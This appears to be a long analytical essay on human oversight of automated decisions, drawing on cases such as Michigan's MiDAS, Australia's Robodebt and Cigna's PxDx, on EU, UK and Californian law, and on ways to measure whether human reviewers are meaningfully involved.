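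The usual figure for the system's error rate is 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that it came from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts: the state reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The agency later rechecked every case from the period in which someone had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

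| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 percent figure therefore seems to come from a batch with an unusually high reversal rate. If all the cases in the first review were among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing.

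The agency reversed findings about half as often when an investigator had handled them, but the investigators may not explain the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. For example, claimants who answered the agency's questions may have been more likely to get an investigator, which would have given the investigators better information to start with. The agency also says that it referred cases for "further review or action", so it is unclear how closely anyone examined each one.

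The review covers only people who were penalised, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose both groups started with the same mix, in which 85 of every 100 cases were wrong. For only 44 percent of the investigators' findings to be wrong, they must have cleared at least 73 of those 85 people, or about 86 percent. Participants in the heart-sound trial caught 58 percent of errors when the AI was always wrong. Michigan's investigators could contact claimants and employers, which may have made them much better at catching errors, but they probably also received stronger cases.

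The agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of the decisions it reversed, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter. Someone who earned all their wages in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February would then appear to have been working while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. An investigator who followed it would have made the same mistake as the computer, however carefully they read the file.

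Appeals could have exposed the problem early. The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time. On the agency's figures, appeals resolved only about 7 percent of its fraud findings. Much of the early exposure came from outside the agency. By April 2016 a local television station had been reporting for a year on innocent people accused of fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) recounts, and a member of Congress pressed for the state's review.

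The agency stopped issuing computer-only findings after 22 months. The public got the first count of the system's errors more than three years after its launch, and the full count after almost four. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported. By August the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million, according to another Associated Press report (2017). The official brought in to run unemployment insurance said the aim was "not to place blame or take credit". People who sued the state waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

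Restoring staff did not make the agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, when only trained staff were making fraud findings, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions. That figure includes decisions that did not involve fraud, and appeals often bring out new facts, so it does not measure the staff's error rate.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

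Australia's welfare department began comparing people's declared income with tax records in 1991. According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, when the two did not match, a compliance officer asked the person for payslips. If that failed, the officer usually used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Guidelines let officers spread a year's income evenly across fortnights only after they had tried every other way of finding the real figures. Staff could investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year.

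From September 2016, under a scheme the press called Robodebt, the department sent out about 20,000 letters a week telling people to explain the discrepancy online, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not reply, or could not prove otherwise, the system averaged their income and calculated a debt. Officials wanted as little human involvement as possible because the predicted savings depended on it, and they deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters. This account comes from the public inquiry's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

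Averaging gives wrong results whenever income is uneven. In a hypothetical example, a person earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly declares no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the income is A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10 percent penalty raises this false debt to A$2,860.

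The department knew before the scheme began that averaging often produced inaccurate debts. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those people will still have owed something, so this is not the share who owed nothing. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of people did not respond, so most debts would probably come from averaging. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

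Public debate at the time used a much lower error rate, 20 percent. The department had said that about 80 percent of its initial letters led to a debt, and critics called the rest errors. But that rate included only people who ended up with no debt, so those who gave up or never saw the letter were not counted as errors.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Robodebt inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* includes the view that the report's key message was basically "There should have been a human in the loop". But for a year before the online system, staff ran a manual version of the scheme and used averaging when people did not reply. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before the system could calculate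 an averaged debt, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

The faulty rule could therefore do harm even with people in the process, and removing them mainly increased the scale of that harm. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken compliance officers 43 years at their old pace. Because human work was expensive, it had limited how many people a bad policy could reach. This benefit of human involvement does not depend on skill or vigilance.

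The errors persisted even though employees noticed them. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Canberra Times reported that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with supervisors in 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017, then retired that year with her warnings unheeded. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, another employee said that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system" against evidence people had already provided. These employees had the information and competence to find the errors, but no authority to change the outcome.

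Outside checks failed too. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method, and the tribunal made this easier by not publishing the decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information available. The inquiry later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, first by withholding the 2014 legal advice and then by explaining it away with a false account. For two years after the Ombudsman's report, ministers and officials cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

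The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, when a Federal Court case was about to end in a declaration against it. That was five years after the first legal warning and more than four after the scheme began. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had promised that the budget package that launched the scheme would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

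Holding individuals accountable for it took longer. A taskforce found that two former department heads and ten other officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, SBS reported. The inquiry also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), and NACC (2026) announced in March that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that one intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted, because too little of the evidence is admissible in a criminal court.

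Senior officials knew enough about Robodebt, and had enough control over it, to deserve blame, so it was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It was not a moral crumple zone either, since the officials named in these findings were senior and the compliance officers had given the warnings. A human signature on each debt would have added little. For most of a decade, nobody had the power to make those senior officials explain themselves.

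The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review, published business rules, a body to audit automated systems, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. None would require a person to approve every automated decision, but one sets a narrow minimum for human involvement. Staff should have to contact a welfare recipient before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file, and the marker should never expire automatically.

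### Denying medical claims in bulk

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described PxDx, a system that kept doctors in the claims process at the American health insurer Cigna. Many states expect a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and sent the mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file.

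Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can assess a medical claim in that time, so if the figure is right, the review was almost entirely nominal.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology that sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. But a patient whose insurer refuses to pay after treatment may still get the bill. The speed of the reviews does not show how many denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under the terms of the policy. Appeals would not show this either, since one company document estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. That low expected rate may help explain how the system ran for more than a decade before the press described it.

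Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. Cigna could name the doctor who signed each denial, but a doctor who never opened the file could not have explained the decision to the patient.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

People who overrule a system can also make its decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. An algorithm predicted which defendants would commit misconduct if released before trial and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation and had information the algorithm lacked, such as what they heard in court.

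Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. The researchers could use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They then estimated whether each judge's overrides did better or worse than following the algorithm.

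In one study, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more often, and to react less strongly to striking events.

Random overrides do harm when the algorithm is reasonably good. Suppose 10 percent of the people it would release would commit misconduct if released, compared with 30 percent of those it would detain. A judge who picks 100 people at random from each group and swaps their outcomes causes 20 extra cases of misconduct. To do better than the algorithm, the judge has to know something about those people that the score leaves out.

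Michigan's error rate would have produced the opposite result. If 85 of 100 fraud findings were wrong, an investigator who cleared people by tossing a coin would have corrected about 42 wrong findings and reversed about seven correct ones. Even a poor reviewer helps when the machine is usually wrong, as the break-even condition implies. The bail study is strong evidence against letting every judge freely override a good algorithm, but weak evidence against human review of a system whose accuracy nobody has checked. An organisation that has just automated a process may not know how accurate its system is.

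### Why failures dominate the record

Case records are useful for understanding why errors last, because investigators can read the emails and question the people who wrote them, but they are almost useless for estimating how often full automation goes wrong. If 1,000 organisations fully automated a decision, ten of the systems failed badly, and half of those failures led to an inquiry, the public record would contain five failures and no successes, because systems that work don't prompt inquiries. The record would look the same if 100 systems had failed badly and one in twenty of those failures had led to an inquiry.

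The known cases also omit some failures. MiDAS and Robodebt demanded money from people, who had good reason to object. A system that wrongly decided not to tell people about a benefit they could claim might harm just as many without prompting complaints. The known cases could therefore make full automation look more or less dangerous than it is.

These cases also lack a fair comparison with human decisions. The Robodebt inquiry did not recheck a random sample of the 20,000 investigations that staff had completed each year, so the old error rate is unknown. In Michigan, 44 percent of decisions in cases with an investigator were reversed, which would have been a scandal if the computer's rate had not been higher. Rechecking random samples of old decisions could supply the comparison, but only if researchers chose which systems to study before anyone knew how those systems had performed.

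## What the law counts as meaningful involvement, and how to measure it

Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening a file, while Michigan's investigators could at least contact the claimant. A law that required only a human signature would treat these cases alike, so several laws try to separate meaningful involvement from nominal review. Under most of these laws, the special rules for automated decisions no longer apply if a person is meaningfully involved. Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act requires organisations to appoint competent overseers, and none specifies what share of the work people must do.

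### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

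Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, a company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by paying someone to approve every decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information. If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant might have been left without an explanation, since the agency would have owed none and the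 lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

After this ruling, a loan officer's signature matters less than how the officer uses the score. The agency has in effect decided if a bank's officers simply refuse everyone below a certain number, but probably not if they telephone applicants and sometimes depart from the score because of what they learn. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Officers might follow the score in 95 percent of cases because they are careless or because the score is very good.

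In February 2025, the same court strengthened the duty to explain in a case about an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. People can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data, and a mathematical formula alone is not enough. So somebody has to understand the system well enough to describe it in ordinary language, even if nobody reviewed the original decision.

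### Uber's reviewers

In one Dutch case, Uber closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. The company said that its risk team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the city's court of appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. The employees worked in Kraków, and the drivers had no opportunity to be heard.

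A second reviewer added little here because neither reviewer had the driver's account. A driver can know things that are missing from the fraud software's data, such as why a trip took an odd route.

The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) says the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. The software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. The French regulator CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the company also says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers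 can challenge them.

The authority found no human involvement at all, so the fine does not show how much would have been enough. The 2023 judgment is therefore the better guide for a company that already employs reviewers. The fine also came slowly, as CNIL had received the complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, in 2020.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents member states' governments, because it appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

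A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right not to be subject to an automated decision but clarifies the exception for contracts. A company would not be barred from fully automating a decision just because a human could also make it. At present, someone refused a loan might argue that full automation was not necessary for the contract, because the bank's loan officers could have decided. The draft would remove this argument for keeping people involved.

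The proposal was not yet law in December 2026, so Article 22 still stood in its original form. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that talks on a final text could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The similarly named Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but it amends the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, not the GDPR.

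### The British and Californian definitions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation when involvement counts as meaningful.

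The British articles also loosen the old restriction. An organisation can now fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and arranges human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, British law therefore guarantees human involvement only after someone objects. This costs far less than reviewing everything, but it depends on people noticing errors and complaining, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of its patients to appeal.

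Using involvement as a threshold gives firms an incentive to provide only as much human review as the law requires. A British lender that fully automates its refusals has to inform applicants and offer each of them human intervention. If it instead hires reviewers who do just enough to count as meaningfully involved, those duties no longer apply, though the reviewers may catch few errors. Some applicants would then have fewer rights than under full automation, without getting better decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR creates the same incentive, which is why courts have to examine what reviewers actually do.

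Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in a report on AI published on 14 September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

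The committee's standard is a recommendation to the government, and it would be hard to meet. Even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms. If independence means that the machine's output has no influence, few reviewers who see the output first will qualify. A more workable reading is that reviewers must examine evidence beyond the output and be able to explain why that evidence supports the decision.

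California's rules on automated decision-making technology are easier to check. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using the technology for such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer does or has all of the following:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
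2. The reviewer analyses the output along with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would fail the second condition, as would the Robodebt officers who were not allowed to check results against evidence people had already sent. But the Californian definition, like the others, does not cover whether reviewers find errors. A reviewer could understand the output, read the whole file, have full authority and still accept nearly every mistake.

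### What the AI Act demands of overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to risk. Its high-risk category includes many systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

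Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The act comes closest to a numerical minimum in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

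None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were generally due to apply from August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the act, such as those above, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards that companies could follow to show compliance, and it dealt with quality management, so companies have no agreed European standard for testing whether oversight is effective. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to meet the requirement or who the overseer should be.

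The act also does little to keep overseers competent. Article 26 presumably requires them to have the necessary competence for as long as the deployer uses the system, but neither it nor Article 14 prescribes tests of unaided performance, practice without the AI or any other means of maintaining skill. A hospital that appointed excellent radiologists as overseers would have no specific duty to check, years later, whether they could still read a scan unaided.

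A separate duty on training has become weaker. Article 4 originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording, which requires them only to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy. They need not guarantee any specific level for anyone. Even the old version would not have preserved professional skill, because a radiologist can understand how an AI system fails and still become worse at finding tumours.

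### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), the best-known criticism of these rules, reviewed 41 policies. According to the summary in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

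Green argues that all these policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, whereas studies suggest they cannot do so reliably. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because they reassure the public about algorithms that governments should not be using. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, it can blame that official, while the agency's leaders and the company that sold the software escape scrutiny.

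The evidence since 2022 mostly supports the first step. Doctors in the heart-sound trial missed many errors, and most of the bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm. But how much a reviewer helps depends on the system and on what the reviewer knows. When a system is usually wrong, as in Michigan, even a poor reviewer helps. The second step is a claim about politics, and Robodebt suggests that officials can also defend a flawed system without pointing to any reviewer, since they cited the Ombudsman's report instead.

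Green proposes overseeing the institution instead of relying on the individual reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The department behind Robodebt already knew that averaging often produced inaccurate debts. If this proposal had required it to publish evidence on accuracy before starting, the scheme might never have begun. But officials misled the cabinet and the Ombudsman, and they could have misled a public review too unless outsiders had access to the data. The proposal also fits governments better than companies, which do not normally seek democratic approval for the software they buy.

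Correcting errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including justifying decisions, taking responsibility and adding friction that slows a process down. A reviewer who fails at one of these may succeed at another. In Australia, for example, slow manual investigations had limited the damage that income averaging could do. But these other roles do not justify a rule whose stated purpose is to catch errors if it fails to catch them. A legislature should decide which role it wants a person to fill, because each role needs a different design.

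Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that reviewers are unreliable but thinks the usual analysis looks too narrowly at one person facing one machine. Professionals stay competent partly by asking colleagues for advice, working with developers and dealing with the people their decisions affect. An AI system that appears certain may discourage them from consulting anyone. On this view, lawmakers should protect those relationships as well as the reviewer's right to intervene. The essay does not test whether protecting them improves error detection, but the Uber judgment fits the argument well, because the reviewers in Kraków had no contact with the drivers.

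Green's demand for evidence leaves open what an agency, company or court should measure to find out whether a person is meaningfully involved.

### Three places to put a person

Chiodo and colleagues begin with the structure of the process. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from theoretical computer science. This is a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question, and here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different final results, not counting cases where the process stops. Counting the real questions gives three types of human involvement, which the paper illustrates with software that plans a car journey.

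| Structure | Real questions | Route-planning example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | None | The software proposes one route and the driver can take it or ignore it |
| One decision at the end | One | The software offers the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable route, and the driver chooses |
| Repeated interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver wants to visit a sibling, and after several questions the software suggests a train or another day |

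The definition excludes some arrangements that only look like involvement. If a program consults a loan officer five times and uses none of the answers, none of the questions is real. Asking the officer for the sum of one and one would technically be a real question if the program used the answer, but a machine could answer it just as well, so it would bring no human judgement into the process. An auditor therefore has to check the content of the questions as well as their number.

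Under this scheme, Chiodo and colleagues classify the SCHUFA case as monitoring only. The lender seemed to make one decision at the end, but if it looked only at the score, a simple program could have replaced it. This classification is helpful, although the court reached its result differently, by treating the credit agency's score as the decision.

Each structure can fail in its own way. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. The employee at the wheel could only brake or take over, and had gone 19 minutes with nothing to do. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before it, roughly human reaction time. The driver, who had been looking down, was the only one to face criminal liability. At Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019, people had to confirm a fire alarm before calling the fire brigade.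 The alarm did not specify where the fire was, a guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and the call came more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend that the law require a person to make at least one real decision at the end, and ideally to interact with the system repeatedly. A credit officer who sees only a final probability can't tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. If the system asks the officer during the assessment whether a postcode is relevant, or what could substitute for a missing credit history, the officer can steer the assessment and may notice an improper question.

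This improvement makes responsibility harder to assign, which the paper describes as an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. Repeated interaction lets a person see more of the process and influence it, but each answer changes what the system does next, and each question changes how the person thinks about the case. If the officer and the system exchange 15 messages and wrongly refuse a loan, it may be impossible to establish whose contribution caused the refusal. Responsibility is much easier to assign when the person makes a single decision at the end, though they may understand far less of what they are approving.

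"Unavoidable" seems too strong, because the argument for it is theoretical and the paper does not test it on a working system. A bank could save the exchange and rerun it many times with one of the officer's answers changed. If the system then approved the loan in most of the runs, that answer probably mattered. This would not separate the effects of every combination of answers, but it would often help identify which ones mattered. The weaker claim, that closer collaboration makes blame harder to assign, is convincing. It is awkward for a minimum-involvement rule, which is supposed to improve both error detection and accountability.

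For cases where the harm can't be traced to one party, Chiodo and colleagues point to British rulings on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often been exposed by several employers, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A similar approach could divide the cost of a wrongful refusal between a bank and its software supplier, instead of leaving it with the officer whose name is on the file.

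### How much of the outcome a person contributes

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two Israeli engineering researchers, proposed a way to put a number on a person's influence in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020). It measures the share of the information in the outcome that comes uniquely from the human:

Responsibility = H(Z | M) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and M is everything the machine contributed. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, counted in bits. An outcome that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z | M) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for someone who knows M. If H(Z | M) is 0, the machine's contribution determined the outcome and the person's share is zero.

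Suppose a system recommends approving half of a bank's loan applications and refusing the rest. A loan officer makes the final decisions and reverses the same proportion of recommended approvals and refusals. Half of all applicants still get a loan, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the officer reverses 10 percent of the recommendations, they predict the final decision with 90 percent accuracy, leaving about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The officer's share is therefore about 47 percent.

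| Recommendations reversed | Officer's share of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

The share rises quickly because a few unpredictable reversals make every recommendation less informative about the decision. The last row follows from the definition, because the recommendation still predicts the decision perfectly if the officer always does the opposite.

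The measure would identify a reviewer who approves everything, and it allows comparisons between processes with different structures. But it measures only how much reviewers influence decisions, not whether they improve them. An officer who decides by tossing a coin reverses half of the recommendations and gets a share of 100 percent. An officer who reverses 10 percent of them gets a share of 47 percent, whether the reversals help creditworthy applicants or are made at random.

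It also leaves out human work that duplicates the machine's. An officer who studies every file independently but nearly always reaches the same conclusion as an excellent system has a unique contribution close to zero, as does one who never opens a file. The difference between these officers is crucial for a law concerned with whether anyone assessed the case, but it matters little when deciding whether the review changes outcomes enough to be worth its cost.

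Douer and Meyer can also calculate in advance what share an ideal person would have, given how well the person and the machine each distinguish good cases from bad. When the machine is far better, a sensible person mostly follows it and contributes little, whatever their formal role. A law that required a large human share in such cases would lead to more mistakes. In their later laboratory experiments, these predictions correlated strongly with what participants actually contributed, except that people with poor ability and a superior system relied on it less than they should have.

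Douer and Meyer use "responsibility" to mean causal influence, which is different from blame. A doctor who signs denials without reading them and a clerk whose manager forbids any objection both have a share of zero. The doctor may deserve blame for not looking, but the clerk does not. A low share is best treated as a reason to ask why the person had so little influence.

### Time, overrides and accuracy

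Most organisations will probably rely on simpler figures that their software already records. The easiest is time per case. A very short time can prove that a review was nominal, as at Cigna, but a long time doesn't prove that it was meaningful, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages are especially misleading. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of five difficult cases and approves the other 95 almost instantly averages about 30 seconds per case, the same as one who spends 30 seconds on every case. If a regulator set a minimum time, a company could comply by disabling the approve button until that time had passed.

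The override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that a reviewer changes, seems closer to what the law requires, but a rate of zero could mean either that the system made no mistakes or that nobody reviewed its decisions. Hennis, writing for a company that sells compliance training, suggests that reviewers should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real". Treating overrides as proof of involvement, however, would encourage reviewers to change a few decisions for appearances.

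A third indicator is the share of overrides that were right. It exposes random overrides, but it leaves out the errors the reviewer never noticed. The table compares five reviewers who each handle 1,000 decisions:

| Reviewer | Errors by the AI | Overrides | Overrides that were right | Errors missed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a perfect AI | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
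| Absent | 50 | 0 | – | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 40 | 5% | 48 | 86 |
| Skilled | 50 | 40 | 80% | 18 | 26 |
| Objects only when certain | 50 | 5 | 100% | 45 | 45 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, as do the third and fourth. The last reviewer has a perfect record on overrides but removes only a tenth of the errors. This reviewer could still look better in an annual appraisal than the skilled reviewer, who removes almost two-thirds.

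Organisations often cannot tell whether an override was right. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A loan officer who is good at overriding the AI's refusals but terrible at overriding its approvals could therefore have an excellent measured record.

To find the errors a reviewer missed, someone has to recheck the decisions the reviewer accepted, which takes a lot of work when errors are rare. The earlier reviewer of 10,000 decisions catches 60 of 100 errors, so about 0.4 percent of the accepted decisions are still wrong. Independent experts who recheck 500 of them would find two errors on average. If the reviewer had checked nothing, the experts would find five on average, but about one time in eight they would find two or fewer. A sample of 500 therefore cannot reliably distinguish a fairly good reviewer from an absent one, which is a strong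 practical reason to plant known errors in the work.

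## Setting the minimum, its cost and its substitutes

An organisation that can test its reviewers with planted errors can base a minimum on what they catch, as well as on how much work they do or which decisions they make. Consider a hospital pharmacy where an AI system checks prescriptions for dangerous doses. A minimum there could take four forms:

| Minimum | Example | What it secures | What it leaves open |
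|---|---|---|---|
| A share of cases | Pharmacists check 10% of prescriptions without the AI | Regular practice, and results to compare with the AI's | Whether pharmacists check carefully |
| Reserved decisions | Only a pharmacist may approve chemotherapy for a child | A person with authority over the most serious cases | Skill in all other cases |
| An amount of practice | Each pharmacist works two shifts a quarter with the AI turned off | Recent experience for everyone | Whether the practice is enough |
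| A tested level of detection | Pharmacists must catch 80% of planted dosing errors without the AI | The ability to find errors | Whether pharmacists use that ability in daily work |

Of the four levels, only the tested level, a detection floor, measures what errors people can find. But a pharmacist who passed a test in March may be unable to explain a decision made in June. A hospital that wants both accountability and error detection probably needs to reserve some decisions for people as well as set a detection floor.

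### Decisions reserved for people

*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* calls reserved steps "non-delegable junctures". In these steps, people write the standards for good work, and the steps remain theirs however capable the AI becomes. The paper's example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories. The paper reserves three steps for people: curating the knowledge the AI works from, refining the category definitions, and checking the interpretation through discussion.

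This approach suits work in which people decide what counts as a good result. It suits dosing errors less well, because whether a dose is dangerous is a matter of fact, which the AI may judge better. The stronger reason to reserve decisions about a child's chemotherapy for a person is that the parents can then question someone who made the decision. The paper proposes a design but does not show that people perform the reserved steps well. For example, a researcher could approve new category definitions without reading them.

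*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "safety floors", mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. Without them, AI agents competing on price and speed would have a reason to skip expensive checks. However, another machine could carry out these checks, so a safety floor does not necessarily keep a person involved.

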